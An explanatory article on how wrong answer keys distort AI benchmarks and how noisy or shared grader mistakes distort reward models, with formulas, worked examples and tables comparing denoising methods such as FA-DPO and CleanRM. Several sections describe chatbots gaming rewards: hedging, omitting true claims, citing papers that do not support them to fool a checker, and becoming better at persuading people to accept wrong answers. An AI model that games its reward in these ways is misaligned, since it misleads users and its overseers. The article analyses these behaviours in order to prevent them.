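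The errors in the old version probably made models look more limited than they were. If correct answers had earned no credit on the 147 problems that Epoch later corrected or removed, a perfect model would have scored only 58%. In October 2025, an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and estimated that they could solve less than 70%. The 57% and 58% figures may be close by coincidence, because a small error in a problem doesn't always change its answer.

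### Which answers to recheck first

An organiser who can't recheck a whole test should start with the questions on which strong models agree with one another but not with the answer key. There are usually many ways to get a hard question wrong, so if models from several developers independently arrive at the same 12-digit number, they are more likely to have found the right answer than to have made the same random mistake. Agreement is weaker evidence on a multiple-choice test, because three models that each choose at random among four wrong options will all pick the same one about 6% of the time.

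Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 200 of the reference answers are wrong. Three strong models agree on a different answer from the key's for 100 of those 200 questions. They also do so for 40 of the 800 questions where the key is right, because they make some of the same mistakes. Rechecking these 140 questions would uncover 100 wrong reference answers, compared with about 28 from rechecking 140 random questions. Reviewers should work out their own answers before seeing the key or the models' answer, as in other audits that use models to flag labels. Otherwise they may replace some of the 40 right answers with wrong ones.

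Even if they make no mistakes, 100 wrong answers remain among the other 860 questions. Some will be on questions that the models can't solve, where the models' answers differ from one another as well as from the key. These may be the hardest questions in the test, the ones on which the next generation of models will be compared. Zhai and colleagues had experts recheck questions that several strong models kept failing, which can catch some of these errors.

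Models' stated confidence may help identify faulty question statements. After Zhai and colleagues repaired such statements, models' average confidence in their answers rose by about 2 to 11 points, depending on the model. An organiser could check the wording of questions on which strong models report unusually low confidence. Low confidence won't reveal a wrong reference answer to a clear question, because the model isn't given the answer key.

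The rule also misses questions on which models repeat the expert's mistake. FutureHouse thinks the ampule answer may have come from a misleading slide on a California government website. AI research tools that find the same slide often give the same one-hour answer, so they seem to confirm the key. Zhai and colleagues therefore don't treat agreement between models as proof that an answer is correct.

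As in other audits where a model flags questions to check, the organiser also needs to recheck a random sample of the other 860 questions to estimate how many errors remain.

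## Training reward models on labels that contain errors

Wrong labels in a reward model's training data can change what a chatbot says, whereas a wrong answer key only lowers its score. If graders make mistakes at random, the reward model usually still learns to prefer true answers, but less strongly. If graders share a mistake, the reward model learns it too, and more labels from the same graders reinforce the mistake. Several statistical methods handle random mistakes well, but correcting a shared one requires labels from people who don't share it or a good guess about where the graders go wrong.

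### From pairwise judgments to a reward

Graders often see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Most reward models turn these choices into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a grader prefers the first is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The predicted split among graders depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards. A gap of 0 means that graders are evenly split, and a gap of 2.20 means that 90% prefer the first answer. Developers train the reward model by adjusting its gaps to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair, the best-fitting gap is ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share of graders who chose the first answer.

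The reward model then scores new answers from a chatbot, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, with strength β, keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give the standard solution to this trade-off:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose the original chatbot was equally likely to give either of two answers, and their rewards differ by 2.20. Training makes the higher-reward answer 9 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and 81 times as likely with β = 0.5. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same result by training the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

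### Random mistakes weaken the reward

Suppose 90% of careful judgments would favour a true answer over a false one, but lapses of attention reverse a random 20% of all judgments. The true answer then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the recorded comparisons, and the learned gap shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05. In general, if the true preference is p and a share ε of judgments is flipped, the recorded preference is:

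(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

| Judgments flipped | True preference 90%: recorded share and gap | True preference 99%: recorded share and gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90%, 2.20 | 99%, 4.60 |
| 10% | 82%, 1.52 | 89%, 2.11 |
| 20% | 74%, 1.05 | 79%, 1.35 |
| 30% | 66%, 0.66 | 70%, 0.83 |
| 40% | 58%, 0.32 | 60%, 0.40 |

If graders' mistakes are random, the true answer keeps the higher reward as long as fewer than half the judgments are flipped, but large reward gaps shrink more than small ones. Without flips, an answer that loses 99% of comparisons is penalised about twice as heavily as one that loses 90%. With 20% of judgments flipped, it is penalised only about 1.3 times as heavily, so the chatbot has less reason to avoid glaring errors in particular.

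Random mistakes also make close preferences harder to detect. To distinguish a true preference of 55% from an even split, a developer needs about 380 error-free judgments, or about 1,060 if 20% are flipped. More labels from the same graders do help with this problem.

### Shared mistakes reverse it

Suppose most graders believe goldfish forget everything within seconds, although goldfish can remember things for months. If 70% of graders prefer an answer that repeats the myth, the correct answer gets a reward 0.85 lower. With 20 judgments, the 95% interval for that 70% runs from about 50% to 90%, so the reward model has only weak evidence for the myth. With 2,000 judgments, the interval is 68% to 72%. The extra labels give a more precise estimate of how strongly graders prefer the wrong answer.

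A chatbot can also gain by hedging. Suppose it is equally likely at first to give the correct answer, repeat the myth or say only that estimates of goldfish memory vary. Graders compare the correct answer with each of the other two. Accurate graders prefer it to the myth 90% of the time and to the hedge 80% of the time. Graders who share the false belief prefer it only 30% and 40% of the time. After training, the chatbot's answers would be divided like this:

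| Graders | β | Correct answer | Hedge | Myth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 73% | 18% | 8% |
| Accurate, with 20% random flips | 1 | 55% | 26% | 19% |
| Sharing a false belief | 1 | 21% | 31% | 48% |
| Accurate | 0.5 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| Accurate, with 20% random flips | 0.5 | 74% | 16% | 9% |
| Sharing a false belief | 0.5 | 12% | 26% | 63% |

Lowering β makes the chatbot follow the reward more closely. This compensates for random label flips, raising the rate of correct answers from 55% to 74%, but it worsens a mistake that the graders share. The average reward rises in both cases, so a developer who sees only the reward can't tell them apart.

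Rewards for single claims create a similar incentive. Suppose a chatbot gets 1 point for each claim that graders accept, loses 1 point for each claim they reject and gets nothing for leaving a claim out. If graders wrongly reject a surprising but true claim 60% of the time, stating it earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so the chatbot does better by leaving it out. If the chatbot instead loses 3 points for a rejected claim, it does better by leaving out any true claim that graders reject more than 25% of the time. A harsh penalty meant to discourage false claims can therefore also discourage true ones.

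Researchers found in 2024 that training a model on human approval can raise the rate at which people accept its wrong answers.

### What corrupted labels do in practice

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, measured the effect of random mistakes by corrupting HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which people compared pairs of answers on a seven-point scale. The scale runs from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). They replaced some labels with random ones, trained a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, and tested it on two sets of uncorrupted comparisons. Three of the seven possible labels point the opposite way from any stated preference, so replacing half the labels reverses only about 21% of preferences:

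| Labels replaced at random | Preferences reversed (expected) | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Guessing would score 50% on RewardBench, so the model trained with half the labels replaced kept about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. Small differences between scores are unreliable. For example, on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the model scored 62% with half the labels replaced, but the one with three-quarters replaced scored 72% despite having worse data.

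The same paper also reports that accuracy hardly changed under "systematic" noise, even when every label was corrupted. But this noise moved each label one step up or down the scale with equal chance, so the errors had no common direction and could turn a slight preference into a tie but never into the opposite preference. The result shows that reward models tolerate graders who are imprecise about how much better an answer is, but not that they tolerate graders who share a false belief.

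Xu and colleagues tested something closer to a mistake that graders share. They chose which pairs to flip with a formula based on features such as answer length, so the flipped pairs had traits in common. Purely random flips would have left no pattern for a model to learn. On HH_Golden, where the better answer is usually much better, a small model trained with standard DPO on unflipped pairs was right on 98.9% of test pairs. With 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of training pairs flipped, its accuracy was 93.5%, 83.5%, 73.3% and 58.6%. If the test set has a similar mix of pairs, a model that had learned to prefer the worse answer on exactly the kinds of pairs that were flipped would score 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. Standard DPO therefore seems to have learned most of the mistakes.

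The effect on the answers the models wrote was less consistent. On HH_Golden, another language model chose the DPO-trained model's answers over the starting model's 87% of the time with no preferences flipped and 34% of the time with 10% flipped. On UltraFeedback, a larger dataset with ratings by GPT-4, this win rate stayed between 56% and 67% with no steady trend. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a 10% increase in flipped preferences could reduce such win rates by 30%.

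Reward models can learn a systematic bias even without deliberately flipped labels. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained a standard Bradley–Terry model on 40,000 comparisons from a public collection. They tested it on pairs in which the worse answer had been made longer and better formatted. The model's reward correlated with length at 0.488, and it chose the better answer only 33.6% of the time, well below chance. Duan and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent graders and to neural networks' tendency to rely on easy cues. Graders who prefer confident wording could similarly teach a reward model to favour words like "unquestionably" over an accurate date.

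Their alternative builds the reward from a small number of non-negative factors and pushes the weights of unhelpful ones toward zero. This reduced the correlation with length to 0.123. It also did better than the standard model when 10–40% of the labels were wrong. The method discourages reliance on superficial cues in general, but it has no information about whether goldfish forget things, so we shouldn't expect it to correct graders' false beliefs.

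### How noisy public preference datasets are

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the share of doubtful labels in five public datasets:

| Dataset | Labels by | Items | Flagged as doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
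| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These figures come from Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained classifier assigns a low probability. The paper reports no human check of the flags. Northcutt and colleagues had people check similar flags on other datasets, and they confirmed only about half.

The two highest figures may reflect the classifier's limits more than the graders' errors. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers people preferred. A good answer can lose to a better one, so its text alone often doesn't show whether it won. The paper's method scores answers one at a time, and its count for HH-RLHF is twice the number of pairs in that dataset's training set, so Cleanlab probably scored each answer separately. If a classifier can't predict which answer won, its predictions will differ from the recorded labels close to half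 the time, even if every grader chose sensibly.

The low figures could be too low, because the classifier learns from the same labels that it then checks. If graders regularly reject surprising true claims, the classifier will learn to predict those rejections and will flag the rare label that accepts such a claim. HelpSteer's 3.6% is therefore weak evidence that its graders share few mistakes.

None of these figures measures factual accuracy. HelpSteer's figure comes from ratings of helpfulness, and PKU-SafeRLHF's comes from ratings of how harmful an answer is. HelpSteer also includes separate ratings for correctness, which is closer to truthfulness, so researchers could run the same test on those. Ideally, people would also recheck a sample of flagged and unflagged labels.

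### Reinforcement learning with an imperfect checker

Some developers replace the reward model with an automatic checker, which gives an answer 1 point if it accepts it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects a share a of correct answers and wrongly accepts a share m of incorrect ones. If a chatbot is right with probability q, its average reward is:

m + (1 − a − m)q

The factor 1 − a − m is Youden's J, which also appears in the Rogan–Gladen correction. If it is positive and the error rates stay constant, the chatbot gets more reward by being right more often, even when many of the rewarded answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 10% of hard questions correctly, and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. Half of the accepted answers will be wrong, but training will still favor correct answers on average because the checker is more likely to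 accept them.

But the error rates probably differ from claim to claim. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the chatbot write several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose three of four answers repeat the goldfish myth, one is correct, and the checker marks the myth as true. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.75, so training makes the three wrong answers more likely and the correct one less likely. Repeating the question won't help if the checker gives the same verdicts every time.

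The error rates can also change during training, because the chatbot shifts toward whatever the checker accepts. The highest miss rate on any kind of wrong answer the chatbot can find therefore ends up mattering more than the average miss rate. Suppose 60% of the chatbot's answers are correct at first and the checker accepts 90% of those. It accepts only 5% of ordinary wrong answers, but 95% of wrong answers that cite a real paper that doesn't support them. Only one answer in a thousand has such a citation at first, so the checker's overall miss rate in an initial test is about 5%. By the formula for new probabilities, these unsupported citations would end up in 20% of answers with β = 0.01 and 97% with β = 0.005.

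This calculation assumes that training continues until the chatbot has fully adapted to the reward, but developers can stop sooner. Pan and colleagues used a β of only 0.001 when they trained chatbots with their reward models, but stopped after 20 updates to prevent this kind of over-optimization. Developers can also have people regrade a fresh sample of accepted answers during training, because a test done before training can't detect what the chatbot has since learned to exploit.

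False alarms can also lead a chatbot to leave out true claims. A chatbot trained against a checker such as VeriScore, which treats unsupported claims as false, could raise its measured factual precision by avoiding obscure facts, making its answers less informative.

### Correcting the loss for known error rates

If a developer knows how often graders make each kind of mistake, they can adjust the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, a later paper by much of the same team, give the formulas for labels on single answers. Let ℓ₁ be the model's loss if the claim is true and ℓ₀ its loss if the claim is false. With false-alarm rate a and miss rate m, the corrected losses are:

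recorded as true: [(1 − m)ℓ₁ − aℓ₀] / (1 − a − m)

recorded as false: [(1 − a)ℓ₀ − mℓ₁] / (1 − a − m)

Suppose graders wrongly reject 8% of true claims and accept 30% of false ones, as in the earlier example of correcting a score. A claim they recorded as true then counts as 1.13ℓ₁ − 0.13ℓ₀, and one they recorded as false counts as 1.48ℓ₀ − 0.48ℓ₁. For a true claim, the average is 0.92 × (1.13ℓ₁ − 0.13ℓ₀) + 0.08 × (1.48ℓ₀ − 0.48ℓ₁), which equals ℓ₁ apart from rounding. On average, the model therefore trains as if every label were correct.

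The correction can work even when graders reject most true claims of some kind, as long as they reject false claims of that kind more often. Suppose they reject 75% of surprising true claims and 90% of surprising false ones. Then J is only 0.15, and each accepted claim counts as 6ℓ₁ − 5ℓ₀. The average is still right, but each label has such a large effect that the developer would need a great many labels. If graders reject true and false claims of some kind equally often, J is zero and no correction is possible.

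The error rates must also match the kind of claim being graded. Using rates averaged over a whole dataset would correct surprising claims as if they were ordinary ones, leaving most of the shared mistake in place. Nobody can work out the rates from the graders' labels alone. If graders mark 70% of surprising claims false, it may be that 70% are false and the graders made no errors, or that all are true and the graders were wrong about 70% of them.

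### Robust forms of direct preference optimization

For pairs of answers, Xu and colleagues compare two existing versions of DPO that assume one flip rate for all pairs with their own, FA-DPO, which estimates a separate rate for each pair. The methods differ in how strongly each recorded choice pulls on the model. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability p and the flip rate is ε, the strength of the pull is:

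- standard DPO: 1 − p
- cDPO: 1 − p − ε
- rDPO: 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε)
- FA-DPO: (1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε]

With a flip rate of 20%, this gives:

| Model's probability for the recorded choice | Standard DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

cDPO pushes back once the model is more than 80% sure of a recorded choice, since 20% of choices are supposed to be wrong. rDPO pulls harder on every choice, so that correct and flipped labels balance out on average. FA-DPO largely ignores a recorded choice that the model finds very implausible. If it estimates that a pair was flipped with a probability above 50%, it trains toward the opposite choice.

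To estimate the flip rate for each pair, FA-DPO uses the length of the answers, how predictable their text is to the model and how far apart the model's own rewards for them are. It first trains this estimator while the chatbot is still learning the general pattern, then alternates between improving the estimator and the chatbot. The table shows accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs for Pythia-1B, a small language model:

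| Training pairs flipped | Standard DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

Methods that assume a single flip rate for all pairs helped little once 30% of pairs were flipped, because the flips followed a pattern. FA-DPO's score barely dropped. With 40% of pairs flipped, Llama 3.1 8B scored 78.9% when trained with FA-DPO, compared with 65.0% with standard DPO.

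FA-DPO got these results without any clean labels, but the test favored it because the simulated flips came from the same type of formula that it fits, a logistic function of features. Xu and colleagues made the task somewhat harder by letting the estimator use only length in these tests, though length was one of the features that determined the flips. The gain from 68.2% to 73.1% when no flips were added is better evidence about ordinary data, but UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4 instead of people.

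Graders' false beliefs would be a harder test. The unpredictability of a text may help FA-DPO identify surprising claims, but it doesn't show which of them are false and rightly rejected by graders. FA-DPO also discounts labels that contradict what the model has learned, even when those labels could correct it. If the model has learned the goldfish myth and a well-informed grader picks the correct answer, the model may give that choice a probability of only 5%. With an estimated flip rate of 20%, the label's weight in training then falls from 0.95 to 0.12.

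### Filtering out suspicious labels

Another approach removes doubtful labels, as Nahum and colleagues did when they cleaned their training data. SelectiveRM, the method in the first paper by Pan and colleagues, looks for labels that conflict with those of similar answers. It tries to match the model's predictions to the recorded labels with the smallest total difference in meaning and label. It leaves the part with the largest differences unmatched, so those labels don't affect training. If Cleanlab estimates that 20% of labels are wrong, SelectiveRM matches only 80%.

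With 20% of labels flipped at random, SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback, and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. R² is the share of the variation in the test labels that a model explains, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

Filtering works against random mistakes because most similar answers still have correct labels, but it works less well when graders share a mistake. If nine graders reject surprising true claims and a tenth accepts one, SelectiveRM would tend to drop the tenth grader's label because it looks like the error. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, warning that the method may perform poorly when noise resembles the regular patterns of clean data.

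### Learning error rates from a small clean set

CleanRM adds a small set of trusted labels and uses them to estimate separate false-alarm and miss rates for each example:

1. A small network reads an answer and predicts how likely graders are to make each kind of mistake on it.
2. These rates turn each noisy label into an estimate of the true one. With a false-alarm rate of 8% and a miss rate of 30%, "true" becomes 1.13 and "false" becomes −0.48. These values make sense only as averages: for a true claim they average 1, and for a false claim 0.
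3. CleanRM compares the answers and their estimated labels with the trusted set, and adjusts the predicted rates until the two match as closely as possible.
4. It trains the reward model on all the noisy labels, using the corrected loss with these rates.

Pan and colleagues tested this by keeping 5% of the training labels clean and flipping some of the others. The chance of a flip varied between examples and depended on the predictions of a model trained on the clean data. They compared CleanRM with 20 other denoising methods. The table shows R² for ordinary training, for a version of CleanRM with one error rate for all examples, for the best rival and for the full method:

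| Dataset | Ordinary training | One error rate for all | Best rival (TrainRef) | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.100 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

Most of CleanRM's gain over ordinary training came from letting the error rates vary. Its advantage over the best other method is smaller and depends on the measure. CleanRM had the lowest mean squared error on all three datasets, but several other methods had a lower mean absolute error on each.

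The corrected reward models also led to safer chatbots. After training with CleanRM's rewards, Qwen3-8B gave safe responses to 79% of prompts in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, compared with 67% after ordinary reward training. But this test measures refusals, as judged by another language model. Pan and colleagues also used FFT, a benchmark covering factuality, fairness and toxicity, but ran only the toxicity part. They did not test whether CleanRM would make a chatbot more truthful.

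The "clean" labels in these experiments were the datasets' original labels before the artificial flips. For UltraFeedback, those labels came from GPT-4. The experiments therefore show that CleanRM can recover a dataset's original labels, including any mistakes the original graders made.

### The clean labels a shared mistake requires

Of these methods, CleanRM has the best chance of correcting a shared factual mistake, because it uses information from outside the graders' labels. Loss correction with known error rates can also correct one if the developer measures the rates separately for the affected kind of claim. FA-DPO can correct a shared mistake without clean labels only if its features identify where the mistake occurs and the model can learn the right answer from the rest of the data.

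The clean set has to include examples of the kind that graders get wrong. The proof that CleanRM finds the right error rates assumes that almost every noisy example has clean examples with both labels close to it in meaning. For surprising claims, this means true and false ones that resemble each other. A random clean sample may contain very few. HelpSteer has about 37,000 answers, so a 5% sample would have around 1,850. If 1% of those contain a surprising true claim, the sample has only 18 or 19 such answers. At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, the full sample would cost about $14,000 even if each answer contained only one claim.

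A developer who suspects that graders have a particular weakness should collect extra clean labels for it. Measuring a false-alarm rate near 50% to within 10 points takes about 100 true claims of the relevant kind, and measuring a similar miss rate equally well takes about 100 false ones. If the people who label these claims share the graders' false belief, the clean labels will contain the same error, and any correction based on them will preserve it.

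Clean labels can also test a reward model before anyone trains a chatbot with it. The developer can pair 200 surprising but true answers with plausible false ones of similar length and tone, and count how often the true answer gets the higher reward. If that happens in 60% of pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. A result below 50% would mean that training is likely to make the chatbot less truthful on such questions, even if its reward rises.
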